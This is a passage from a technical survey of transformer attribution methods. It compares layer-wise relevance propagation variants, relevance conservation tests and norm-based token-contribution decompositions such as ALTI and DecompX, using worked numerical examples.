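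ConvNeXt-Tiny is another exception. Its hidden values take both signs, so the positive-terms rule lost part of the output. The best rule Gibaru and Nyiri tried splits each neuron's relevance between its positive and negative terms according to how active the neuron is. The most active neuron in a layer sends all its relevance to its positive terms, and a neuron half as active splits it evenly. This rule conserved the output and had the largest gap between the perturbation curves. It has no γ to tune, but they tested it only on image classifiers, and whether it helps in the MLPs of language models is an open question.

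## One backward pass, and whether relevance is in fact conserved

To run LRP on a transformer, one changes a few operations in the forward pass and then backpropagates as usual. Each change keeps the operation's output and alters only its derivative. Arras and colleagues call this modified gradient×input:

1. Look up the token embeddings and track gradients for them. (Token numbers are integers, so they have no derivative.)
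2. Run the model with its gates detached: normalization scales, attention weights and the activation functions' output-to-input ratios. In gated MLPs, detach half of each product instead.
3. Choose the number to explain, either a logit or a difference between logits.
4. Backpropagate from that number once.
5. Multiply each embedding coordinate by its gradient.
6. Add up these products for each token.

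A token with embedding (0.5, −1, 2) and gradient (2, 1, 0.5) has elementwise products of 1, −1 and 1, which sum to a relevance of 1. The same backward pass produces gradients at every layer, so multiplying and summing also works for hidden vectors and single neurons. AttnLRP leaves the softmax unchanged and detaches half of each product in attention.

Step 3 matters because the zero point of a logit is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 5 to the total that the relevances must sum to. LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for Achtibat and colleagues' software, warns that GPT-2 mostly produces negative logits and that its heatmaps can have flipped signs, especially for short prompts. The tutorial therefore starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen word and −1/N at every other word, where N is the number of words in the vocabulary. This explains the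 chosen word's logit relative to the average logit, so a constant added to all the logits almost cancels out. The constant cancels exactly in the difference between two logits, which Arras and colleagues used to explain why a model chose a singular verb over a plural one.

### Why the gradients give the right shares

The proof works backward from the output. The derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1, so its relevance under gradient×input is its own value. Arras and colleagues prove, for each kind of layer, that if relevance equals activation times gradient at the layer's output, the same holds at its inputs and the shares match the explicit LRP rule. Linear layers need no change, and detaching turns normalization and attention into linear layers. Activation functions use the ratio form, and products use the half-detached form. Relevance therefore equals activation times gradient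 all the way back to the embeddings.

The method needs no stabilizer because it passes only gradients backward through the network. An explicit implementation passes the relevance R_j instead, and must divide it by the neuron's value z_j to recover the gradient. Suppose a neuron adds 3 and −3, and the logit has a derivative of 1 with respect to it. The gradient version gives the inputs 3 and −3. The explicit version gives both inputs 0 because the neuron's relevance is 0. Both versions conserve relevance, even though the explicit one assigns none to two inputs that each moved the logit by 3.

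Detaching the ratio doesn't make every rule safe, because it doesn't make the ratio smaller. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the identity rule needs a ratio of about 50.

Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP on 1,000 sentences, comparing their toolbox LRPx with LXT's explicit implementation. LRPx's median speedup was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics card. Detaching can even make the backward pass faster than an ordinary one, because no gradient has to be computed through the detached branches. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per explanation for gradient×input and 0.012 seconds with both of their rules.

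### Current software

LXT now recommends the gradient version by default. Its *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* keeps the older version for debugging and learning how the rules work. In that older version, users have to replace even residual additions by hand, because an addition's ordinary backward step would copy the full relevance to both branches.

LXT's package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists a known problem with Qwen 3, where relevance is skewed toward the first token. It also describes the amount of computation as constant in the number of layers. The number of backward passes is constant, but each pass takes longer in a deeper model. The license note describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

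For the gamma rule, LXT relies on the Zennit library, which attaches rules to a network's modules. Zennit's *Getting started* warns that LRP can give different results for equivalent networks, for example when batch normalization comes before a linear layer instead of after it. Zennit therefore first rewrites a model into a standard form. The basic rule doesn't have this problem within a chain of linear layers, because the gradient is the same however one groups them.

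### DynamicLRP: rules for tensor operations

Every new architecture brings new modules, and each needs a rule. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, instead defines rules for the basic operations that make up modules, such as additions, matrix products and reshapes. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for backpropagation, so it needs no changes to the model.

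PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values that the gradients require. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep a or b, but a rule that divides relevance between them needs their values. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, which it calls a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. It then recomputes the missing input from that value and passes the relevance through the operations it skipped. Modified gradient×input doesn't need these steps because it sends the same gradient to both inputs and multiplies by activations only at the end.

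With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes (99.92%) in 15 models. The models included Llama, the speech recognizer Whisper and the state-space model Mamba. Of the 25 nodes it missed, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba. A node counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the rule suits it.

On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP's gap between the perturbation curves was 1.46, the same as AttnLRP's. Lee and Millan Arias configured DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP's vision settings, with the gamma rule and no relevance through the softmax, so the result mainly shows that the two implementations agree. DynamicLRP ran at 9.7 iterations per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB. Plain gradient×input ran at 59.9 iterations per second, with a gap of about zero. On the convolutional network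 VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69, though Zennit was faster and used less memory.

The text experiment used questions from SQuADv2, whose answers are passages in a given text. The most relevant token was inside the annotated answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. It was inside the model's own answer for 97.5% and 98.6% of questions, respectively.

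### The conservation test

Ali and colleagues tested conservation in two trained models: one that classified movie reviews from SST-2, and a two-layer Graphormer (a transformer for graphs) that recognized MNIST digits from small patches of each image. For every example, they plotted the output score against the sum of the input relevances. If relevance is conserved, all the points lie on the diagonal.

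Ali and colleagues found that with both of their rules, the points lay close to the diagonal, with mild deviations. Gradient×input was much further off, and on MNIST its totals were almost anticorrelated with the output. The researchers call this surprising, but it may be because Graphormer normalizes before each part of a block. In such models, the gradient×input total is roughly the negative of what the blocks contributed.

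### Which rule does most of the work

Ali and colleagues also tested how well the relevances rank the tokens. The activation scores below come from the test described earlier, which restores the real tokens from most to least relevant. Higher scores are better. The pruning test removes tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first, and adds up the squared change in the logits. Lower scores are better in this test because removing irrelevant tokens should barely change the logits.

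| Rules | SST-2, activation | SST-2, pruning | MNIST, activation | MNIST, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.942 | 18.06 |
| Attention rule | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.942 | 18.03 |
| LayerNorm rule | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.947 | 17.55 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.948 | 17.49 |

On each of the nine datasets, the LayerNorm rule alone achieves between 79% and 98% of the total gain in the activation test. The improvement is smaller than the algebra might suggest. A random order scores 0.664 on SST-2, so gradient×input already covers three quarters of the distance from random to the best result, even though its rule destroys almost all the relevance at every norm.

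The attention rule does better on the pruning test. Adding it to the LayerNorm rule lowers the SST-2 error from 1.78 to 1.56, which is 0.22 of the total improvement of 0.54. Used alone, however, it slightly increases the pruning error on three of the nine datasets.

### What a correct total leaves open

Conserving relevance and ranking inputs well are separate properties, and a method needs evidence for each. On MNIST, gradient×input fails the conservation test badly, yet its activation score is only 0.006 below the best, because that score depends only on the order of the relevances. In Mamba, holding the gate constant conserved relevance but ranked inputs worse than the ordinary gradient did.

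A rule can easily conserve relevance at every layer without explaining the prediction. Suppose that at each residual addition, a rule sends all the relevance along the residual stream and none into the block. The relevance then never leaves the position where it started. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the whole logit of 12 for "Arctic" goes to the final "the", and "ice" and "bear" get nothing. The rule would also assign all the relevance to the final "the" in any other prompt that ended with that word.

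This rule would even do well in the question-answering test. RoBERTa scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer, using the vector at that token's position. If the explanation begins at the scores for the chosen start and end, the stream-only rule returns only those two tokens, which are both in the model's answer. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a method traces how the model found the answer.

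Conservation lets us measure relevance in units of the logit. If a token's relevance is 3 and the logit is 12, the token supplied a quarter of the logit under the chosen rules. We can also add up the relevances in one paragraph and compare the sum with that of another. A total that doesn't match the logit can reveal a bug.

Many applications don't depend on relevance being conserved. LXT's tutorial divides the relevances by the largest one before drawing a heatmap, so they are no longer in the units of the model's output. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs the single-pass method on forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. These averages do not sum to a prediction. They stand in for the average squared derivative, but this substitution is reliable only if the inputs have similar scales, because relevance also grows with the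 size of the input.

### Large shares with a small sum

Individual shares can also be arbitrarily large even when relevance is conserved. Suppose the stream holds 10, a block adds −9, and the result of 1 has a relevance of 1. The stream then gets 10 and the block gets −9. If the 10 was itself the sum of 100 and −90, the shares further down are 100, −90 and −9, which still sum to 1. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives a similar example to show that relevance values can become very large at residual connections even though their total stays constant.

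In this example, though, the shares are large because the values are large. Addition leaves the gradient unchanged, so a share can be 100 only if the stream held 100. The cancellation in the explanation therefore also took place in the network.

Such cancellations can still cause rounding errors. LXT's tutorial runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds −999 to −1,000, so shares of 1,000 and −999 would sum to 0 instead of 1. The tutorial switches to 32 bits before adding up a token's coordinates, but the products are still in 16 bits. Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision had almost no effect on how well the methods located a verb's subject.

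### Forcing the total

Chefer and colleagues dealt with the large shares by rescaling. Let R_u and R_v be the total relevances of the two inputs to an addition or a matrix product, and R the relevance to be divided. The rescaled totals are

R_u′ = R · |R_u| / (|R_u| + |R_v|), R_v′ = R · |R_v| / (|R_u| + |R_v|)

In the example with 10 and −9, the stream gets 10/19, or 0.53, and the block gets 0.47. The block's share is now positive, although the block reduced the value from 10 to 1. DynamicLRP's rule for additions, which divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, gives the same shares here. Both rules produce tidy shares by hiding which term reduced the result.

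The rescaling also limits only the totals, so individual relevances can remain large. For example, a stream of (10, −9) and a block output of (−9, 10) sum to (1, 1). If each coordinate of the sum has a relevance of 1, the stream's relevances are 10 and −9, and the block's are −9 and 10. Each pair already sums to 1, so the formula leaves them unchanged.

The same formula works more sensibly for a matrix product. The basic rule gives the full relevance to each factor, so R_u and R_v are equal and the rescaling leaves each factor with half. AttnLRP later derived this uniform rule from a Taylor expansion. Arras and colleagues call the rescaling artificial, which is fair for additions, but for products the rescaling gives the same shares as their own rule.

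The final scores of Chefer and colleagues do not divide the logit among the tokens. Their method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive part and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the resulting matrices across blocks. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a token counted against the answer.

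In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured how much of each translated word came from the source sentence and how much from the words already translated. This required a fixed total, which they set to 1. They counted only positive terms and divided each by their sum, so every share lies between 0 and 1. For the softmax, LayerNorm and residual connections, they took the terms from a Taylor expansion and spread its constant equally over the inputs. The source's share fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token.

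Achtibat and colleagues later reported that both methods can be numerically unstable. They say that Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule for the softmax, and that Voita and colleagues spread the whole remainder of the expansion over the inputs. These two options led to relevances of 10¹⁵ on Llama 2, through division by attention scores of zero.

This criticism fits Chefer and colleagues, who use the basic rule for the product of queries and keys, better than it fits Voita and colleagues. The formula Voita and colleagues published distributes only the layer's value at zero, which for LayerNorm is 0 apart from the learned shift. Below the softmax, they again divide by the sum of positive terms, so no input can receive more relevance than is being distributed.

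The weak point of their method is the matrix product in attention, where the positive-terms rule does not conserve relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues proved. Rescaling the total to 1 hides this error. Suppose the source and the earlier words each contributed half, but the source's relevance passed through one more product and doubled. After rescaling, the source would appear to contribute two thirds. The fall in the source's share during translation is probably more trustworthy than its exact level, since a constant inflation would affect every step similarly.

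### Where relevance still leaks

If every rule for the nonlinear parts conserves relevance, the biases account for whatever is missing from the tokens:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i g_i + Σ_b b g_b

The first sum runs over the input coordinates and the second over all biases, where g_b is the derivative of the output with respect to bias b in the detached network. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of 3, a bias of −1 and an input of 2, so its value is 5. A second layer multiplies this by 0.5 and adds a bias of 1, for an output of 3.5. The input's relevance is 2 × 1.5 = 3, the first bias's is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the second bias's is 1. The three sum to the output, 3.5.

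The backward pass can also compute the bias terms, which show how much relevance the biases take in the trained model, with little extra computation. LXT's tutorial switches off gradients for all the model's parameters to save memory, so one would have to switch them back on for the biases. Setting all biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest for finding bugs, can't show how much relevance they take because it changes the model.

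In BERT and GPT-2, the biases in linear layers and the learned shift in every LayerNorm absorb some of the relevance. The query and key biases are exceptions when attention weights are held constant, because they act only through those weights. GPT-2's total also omits the relevance of its position vectors if one multiplies the gradient by the token embeddings alone, as LXT's example does. Llama has no biases or shifts, and it encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Its token relevances should therefore sum to the logit, up to rounding, if one uses constant attention weights with the identity and half rules. A larger gap under those rules points to a mistake in the code, but a gap is normal under AttnLRP because the softmax absorbs relevance.

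Ali and colleagues attribute the mild deviations from conservation in their test to biases. They counted position vectors as part of the input, so those were not the cause. But their implementation also sent ordinary gradients through the MLP's activation functions, which breaks conservation for GELU. Computing the bias terms would separate the two causes, since any remaining gap would have to come from the activations.

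## How norm-based methods split the same block into vectors

Norm-based methods split each hidden vector into one contribution vector per token. They began as a correction to attention maps, which researchers often read as showing how much each token matters.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention head at position i as a sum of vectors:

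y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Norm-based methods measure token j's contribution to token i by the length ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the output matrix. They use the whole term because the weight is only one factor in it. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and the vector (0.1, 0), and another has a weight of 0.2 and the vector (0, 1.5). The terms are (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.3), so the second token contributes almost four times as much with a quarter of the weight. In a layer with several heads, these methods add a token's terms across the heads before taking the length.

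BERT routinely gives large weights to short vectors. Earlier work had found that its heads give large weights to the separator token between sentences, yet changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of f(x), compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head that attends mostly to the separator therefore adds very little to the stream. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its length), but there was almost no such pattern in the weights.

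The lengths also matched words between languages better than the weights did. In a German–English translation model, linking each English word to the German word with the largest contribution gave an alignment error rate of 25.0 in the best layer, compared with 29.8 for the weights. The error rate averaged over all layers was above 60 for both, so a single layer's map is not a reliable guide with either measure.

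### The residual connection and normalization

An attention block also adds the position's own vector x_i and, in BERT, normalizes the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that this block still splits exactly. At the residual connection, x_i simply joins the contribution of token i. For LayerNorm, let y be the sum of the parts y_j. Then

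LN(y) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (y_j − mean(y_j)) / s(y) + β

where s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each part loses its own mean, and all parts share one divisor. The split is exact in the sense that the parts add up for this input. Like the LN-rule, it doesn't predict what would happen without one of the tokens.

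Normalization can reverse which of two contributions has the larger norm. In the earlier example, two heads wrote (2, 0, −2) and (2, 2, 2). The second vector is longer, at 3.46 against 2.83, but subtracting the mean reduces it to zero.

To see how much a block mixes tokens, the 2021 study compared the contribution of all other tokens with a position's contribution to itself:

r_i = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖self‖)

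The answer depends heavily on how much of the block one includes.

| What the analysis of BERT-base includes | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the attention terms | 85.2% |
| … and the residual connection | 22.3% |
| … and LayerNorm | 18.8% |

The residual vector is much longer than what attention adds to it, so most of a position's output comes from its own previous vector. The ratio, which compares vector lengths, was 37% in a tiny BERT with few layers and 15% in BERT-large. Lengths don't add up the way vectors do, so a ratio of 18.8% doesn't mean that 18.8% of the output came from other tokens.

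These early versions treat biases loosely. The value bias b_V is part of f(x), so each token gets credit for a constant in proportion to its attention weight. The study leaves out β because it belongs neither to the context nor to the position itself.

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended the split to the end of BERT's layer, which has a second residual connection and a second LayerNorm around the MLP. They could not split the MLP's nonlinear activation, so they dropped the MLP's output and kept only the part carried by the residual connection. The MLP still has a small influence because the second LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the full sum, which includes the MLP's output. However, the contribution vectors no longer add up to the layer's output.

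Including only the first LayerNorm gave worse results than including neither. On movie reviews, GlobEnc's scores, which account for both LayerNorms, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient×input. The correlation was 0.73 with the residual connection but neither LayerNorm, and −0.21 with only the first LayerNorm. A few coordinates have extreme learned scales in both LayerNorms, and these scales roughly cancel, so the same coordinates dominate an analysis that includes only the first. Agreement with an uncorrected gradient is weak evidence that scores are right, but a change this large shows that where the analysis stops within the layer can determine the ranking.

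### Distance to the output instead of length

Length ignores direction. A vector that points away from the output counts as much as an equally long one that points toward it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the 2021 split of the attention block but replaced the length. Their method, ALTI, asks how close a token's vector T_j comes to the block's output y, using the sum of absolute differences between coordinates:

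c_j ∝ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_j‖₁)

The method then divides the scores by their total so that they sum to 1. It uses absolute differences rather than squares because a few coordinates in these models have very large values, which would dominate if squared.

Take three tokens whose vectors sum to the output (3, 1):

| Contribution vector | Share by length | Share under ALTI |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 67% | 67% |
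| (0, 1) | 17% | 33% |
| (−1, 0) | 17% | 0% |

The last two vectors are equally long, but only one of them contributes positively to the output. ALTI distinguishes them, although it gives the opposing token a score of zero instead of a negative one.

When the output at a coordinate is y > 0, the formula penalizes a token for contributing more than y. If the token contributes t, its score there, |y| − |y − t|, is t as long as t stays below y, but 2y − t beyond that. For example, if the first and third vectors become (10, 0) and (−7, 0), the output is still (3, 1), but ALTI gives all of it to (0, 1). The first token gets nothing, although the first coordinate would be negative without it. With hundreds of coordinates, a token would have to overshoot in many of them to lose its whole score, but large canceling contributions do lower it.

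In deletion tests, ALTI's scores were far better than scores based on vector length. Most of the gain came from measuring each vector's distance to the output, rather than from avoiding squared coordinates. Adding the second LayerNorm made a negligible difference to ALTI but not to GlobEnc, so ALTI's distances seem less sensitive to the extreme coordinates.

### The MLP

The MLP processes each position separately, but its input at each position is already a mixture of tokens. By amplifying some coordinates and suppressing others, it can change which token dominates. In "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the MLP in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" at the masked position.

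Two groups found a way to split the activation function in 2023. Write s for a neuron's input, s_j for token j's part of it, and g for the activation. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replaced the activation with the straight line through the origin and the point (s, g(s)), which gives token j

s_j · g(s) / s

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and described the line in DecompX as a coarse approximation that their own method avoids. In fact the two are the same. The tokens affect the neuron only through their sum, so the integral has a closed form:

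s_j ∫₀¹ g′(ts) dt = s_j · (g(s) − g(0)) / s = s_j · g(s) / s

The last step needs g(0) = 0, which both papers assume. The formulas differ only at s = 0, where the ratio is undefined and the integral gives s_j g′(0). Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integral numerically, but the closed form makes this unnecessary. DecompX also assumes that the activation never decreases. This is false for GELU, but the parts add up to g(s) without that assumption.

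Shapley values are another way to split g(s) into parts that sum to the whole. On a tiny BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar maps, but for a 15-token input, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes and integrated gradients took less than a second.

The real difference between the two papers is in the biases. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as an additional input with a contribution vector of its own, and now move the value bias there too. DecompX offers two options. One, NoBias, drops the bias. The other, AbsDot, divides it among the tokens according to how strongly their vectors z_k align with it:

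ω_k = |b · z_k| / Σ_k′ |b · z_k′|

Suppose a GELU neuron gets 3 from one token, −1.5 from another and −0.5 from its bias. Its total input is 1 and its output is 0.841.

| Treatment of the bias | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate share | 2.524 | −1.262 | −0.421 | 0.841 |
| AbsDot | 2.244 | −1.402 | – | 0.841 |
| NoBias | 2.524 | −1.262 | – | 1.262 |

AbsDot makes the token scores sum to the output by dividing the bias, a constant the tokens did not supply, among them. Because it uses absolute values, a token pointing directly against the bias gets as large a share of it as one pointing along it. Modarressi and colleagues justify the formula mainly by preliminary results. In their tests, leaving out the biases hardly changed how well DecompX ranked tokens, so AbsDot matters mostly for the sign and total of the scores. Giving the bias a separate share better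 shows what the tokens did.

Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions their method covers, but their formula takes one input per neuron and a gated product has two. One can integrate over both branches at once. For the earlier example, with branches of 2 and 1 and a gated product of 1.76, this gives the first branch 0.98 and the second 0.78, which is close to an equal split.

Within a single layer, the earlier methods lost less than one might expect by leaving out the MLP. Kobayashi and colleagues compared contribution maps before and after each component in BERT and GPT-2. The MLP changed the maps, but the next residual connection and LayerNorm undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The MLP's effect also came through a few extreme coordinates that the following LayerNorm shrinks. The researchers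 scored each change on a scale where 0 means that the order of contributions stayed the same. Leaving out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest learned scale lowered the average score from 0.21 to 0.09 for BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 for GPT-2.

Those measurements are of the lengths of hidden vectors, not their effects on a prediction. A short MLP output can still affect the prediction if it points in a direction the final layer is sensitive to.

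### From one layer to the whole model

A split of layer 5 describes the layer's output in terms of the vectors that entered it, which are already mixtures of tokens. Tracing the output back to the input requires chaining this split with those of the earlier layers.

The older way is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for attention weights. They average each layer's weights over the heads into a matrix A, mix it with the identity matrix I to account for the residual connection, and multiply the results across the L layers:

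Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L · Â_L−1 · … · Â_1

Each entry of R sums the contributions of all paths from an input token to a final position. If half of a position's content comes from one vector, and a third of that vector's content comes from "bear", this path adds a sixth to the entry for "bear" at that position.

The assumption that the residual connection contributes a fixed half is very inaccurate for BERT, where the measured mixing ratio is below 20%. GlobEnc and ALTI avoid this assumption by replacing Â with their own contribution matrices, which already include the residual connection.

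Even with a better matrix, rollout reduces each contribution vector to one number before the next layer uses it. Suppose token A contributes (1, 0) to a position and token B contributes (0, 1), so each accounts for half. If a head in the next layer uses only the second coordinate, everything it copies comes from B, but rollout still attributes half of it to A.

DecompX avoids this by carrying the vectors themselves. Write x_j←k for the part of position j's hidden vector that comes from input token k. Leaving out the biases, attention then gives

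z_i←k = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j←k W^h

where W^h combines the value and output matrices of head h. Each token's vectors go through the same weights as the full hidden vector, followed by the residual connections, the norms and the MLP. In the example, A's vector becomes (0, 0) as soon as the head has read it. With AbsDot, the parts sum to the true hidden vector in every layer.

DecompX also sends the vectors through the classifier. Each token gets a signed number for every class, and the tokens' numbers for a class sum to its logit, so there is no need to measure vector lengths. GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the final hidden vector, so their scores are the same for every class.

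Modarressi and colleagues argue that giving up rollout is itself a clear improvement, but their results only partly support this. They mask the most important tokens and measure how much the predicted class's probability drops. Without the classifier step, DecompX has to use vector lengths and is closest to GlobEnc with the MLP added. It did better than that version of GlobEnc on three of four datasets, but on the movie reviews of SST-2 it scored 0.288 against GlobEnc's 0.326. With the classifier step, DecompX scored 0.627 on SST-2, so its whole advantage there came from relating the vectors to a particular class.

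### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, connected contributions to the logit without carrying vectors through the model. Their method, ALTI-Logit, starts from the fact that the last position's final vector is the sum of its embedding and everything the blocks wrote to it. The logit of a word w therefore splits into

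logit_w = x⁰ · U_w + Σ_l attn_l · U_w + Σ_l mlp_l · U_w

where attn_l and mlp_l are the outputs of the two parts of block l at that position. (A model with a final norm, such as GPT-2, needs a constant scale there for the sum to hold.) Attention outputs split further into one vector per source position, as before. The dot product of each of these vectors with U_w is the amount that this position added to the logit through that layer.

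Each source position holds a mixture of information from the input tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides that position's contribution to the logit among the tokens, using ALTI's rollout up to the layer below. In the paper's example, the next word is "time", and two hidden vectors add 10 and 4 to its logit. The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

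This treats "upon" as having supplied half of what the head read from the first vector, but ALTI only measured that it supplied about half of the vector itself. It therefore still loses information as rollout does, one layer below the logit. The signs are also only partly right. A source position can add a negative amount, but ALTI's shares are never negative, so a token that worked against that position's content cannot get the opposite sign.

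ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the MLP outputs back to the tokens. Suppose the logit for "Arctic" is 12, with 7 from the attention layers, 4 from the MLPs and 1 from the last token's embedding. The token scores then divide only the 7. If an MLP in a late layer combined "ice" and "bear" into evidence for "Arctic", its share of the 4 would be credited to that MLP, with no link to either word. Keeping the MLP contributions separate can be useful for studying what the MLPs do, but it means the token scores explain only part of the logit.

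The simpler variant in the same paper skips the rollout and assumes that every position still represents its original token. It matched the grammatical evidence in test sentences about as well as ALTI-Logit, except when that evidence was far from the predicted word. ALTI-Logit did better in those cases because it traces how tokens mix.

Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to Llama by adapting it to RMSNorm and to query heads that share keys and values. Like the other methods here, ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights and the normalization scale constant, so none of these methods credits a token for its effect on the attention weights.

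### The cost of one vector per token

With n tokens, each position has up to n contribution vectors, so a layer needs up to n² vectors instead of n. For BERT-base and 128 tokens, that is 16,384 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 50 MB in 32-bit precision, which is no problem. For Llama-3.2-1B in 16-bit precision, it is about 2 GB per layer at 1,000 tokens and 200 GB at 10,000, even though each position draws only on the tokens before it. The MLP's wider hidden layer needs several times more, unless the tokens are processed in batches.

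The whole analysis also takes roughly n times as long as a forward pass, because the linear layers and the averaging step in attention have to process about n times as many vectors. LRP needs a single backward pass for any number of tokens, but that pass explains only one score. The forward decomposition covers all positions together, and each additional class or word takes one dot product per token. For a single answer to a long prompt, the backward pass needs much less computation.

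Modarressi and colleagues did not test DecompX on GPT-2 or T5 because they lacked computing resources. Kobayashi and colleagues found that running time rose more steeply with input length in larger BERT models, and they expect their method to require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. Their numerical integration adds to that computation, but the method would still produce n² vectors without it.

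Splitting each layer separately is much faster in practice. Modarressi and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute the maps of GlobEnc and all its simpler variants for 256 movie reviews. A gradient method took about 2 hours, but it differentiated every hidden vector with respect to every vector in the layer below, so the comparison doesn't apply to methods that use a single backward pass.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* gives the computational complexity of rollout as dn², for a model with d layers. This low complexity may be one reason rollout on plain attention weights is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, with the fixed weight of one half for the residual connection, and notes that the result does not depend on which class has the highest logit. *Interior interpretability with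 attention rollout* (2026) uses it to study how regression models exchange information between input features. That paper states that "influence" refers to the rollout matrix and not to exactly how the hidden states develop.

Value Zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023), replaces the split with an intervention. It sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's outputs change. Because it reruns the layer with the altered value, it covers the MLP and both normalization layers without linearization. The scores don't sum to a meaningful total, and combining them across layers still requires rollout. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied to speech models both Value Zeroing and the original method of measuring the lengths of attention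 terms.

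## When the forward and backward methods give the same numbers

DecompX pushes one vector per token forward through a transformer, while CP-LRP sends a gradient backward from one logit. With matching settings, they give every token exactly the same share of that logit. The derivation takes a few lines, but no published paper appears to state the full result. Several contain parts of it.

### One linear map, read from either end

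Hold every gate at the value it took on one prompt: the attention weights, the normalization scales and the output-to-input ratios of the activation functions. What remains is a chain of matrix products, additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Apart from the biases, such a chain is linear, so the final vector h at the predicting position is

h = Σ_k M_k x_k + c

Here x_k is the embedding of token k, M_k is a matrix that combines all the routes from token k to h, and c collects everything that comes from biases. Write u for the fixed vector of the word whose logit one wants to explain. Then

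logit = u · h = Σ_k u · (M_k x_k) + u · c

A forward method computes the contribution vector M_k x_k, whose dot product with u is token k's share. A backward pass starts from u and computes M_kᵀu, the gradient of the frozen network's logit with respect to x_k. Gradient×input then takes the dot product of this gradient with x_k. The results are equal because one can bracket a product of matrices either way:

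u · (M_k x_k) = (M_kᵀu) · x_k

Neither method needs to write out M_k, which is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each token in Llama-3.2-3B. Golden (2025) computed these matrices in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* by detaching the gates in Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models. Multiplying the matrices by the token embeddings and summing the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit precision, while using the ordinary gradient instead did not reproduce it.

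Checking that the contribution vectors sum to h in every coordinate is a stronger test than adding up the relevances for one logit. If the vectors sum to h, the token shares sum to the right total for every word in the vocabulary.

### A two-token example

Let x₁ = (2, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). At the second position, an attention head gives these tokens weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Its value matrix is the identity, and a residual connection adds x₂ to the head's output. There is no MLP or normalization. The contribution vectors are

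token 1: 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0)

token 2: 0.75 × (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 1.75)

They sum to h = (0.5, 1.75). If u = (4, 0.5), the logit is 2.875.

The backward method starts with the gradient at h, which is u. This gradient reaches x₁ only through the head, which multiplies it by 0.25. It reaches x₂ through both the head and the residual connection, which together multiply it by 1.75.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
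|---|---|---|---|
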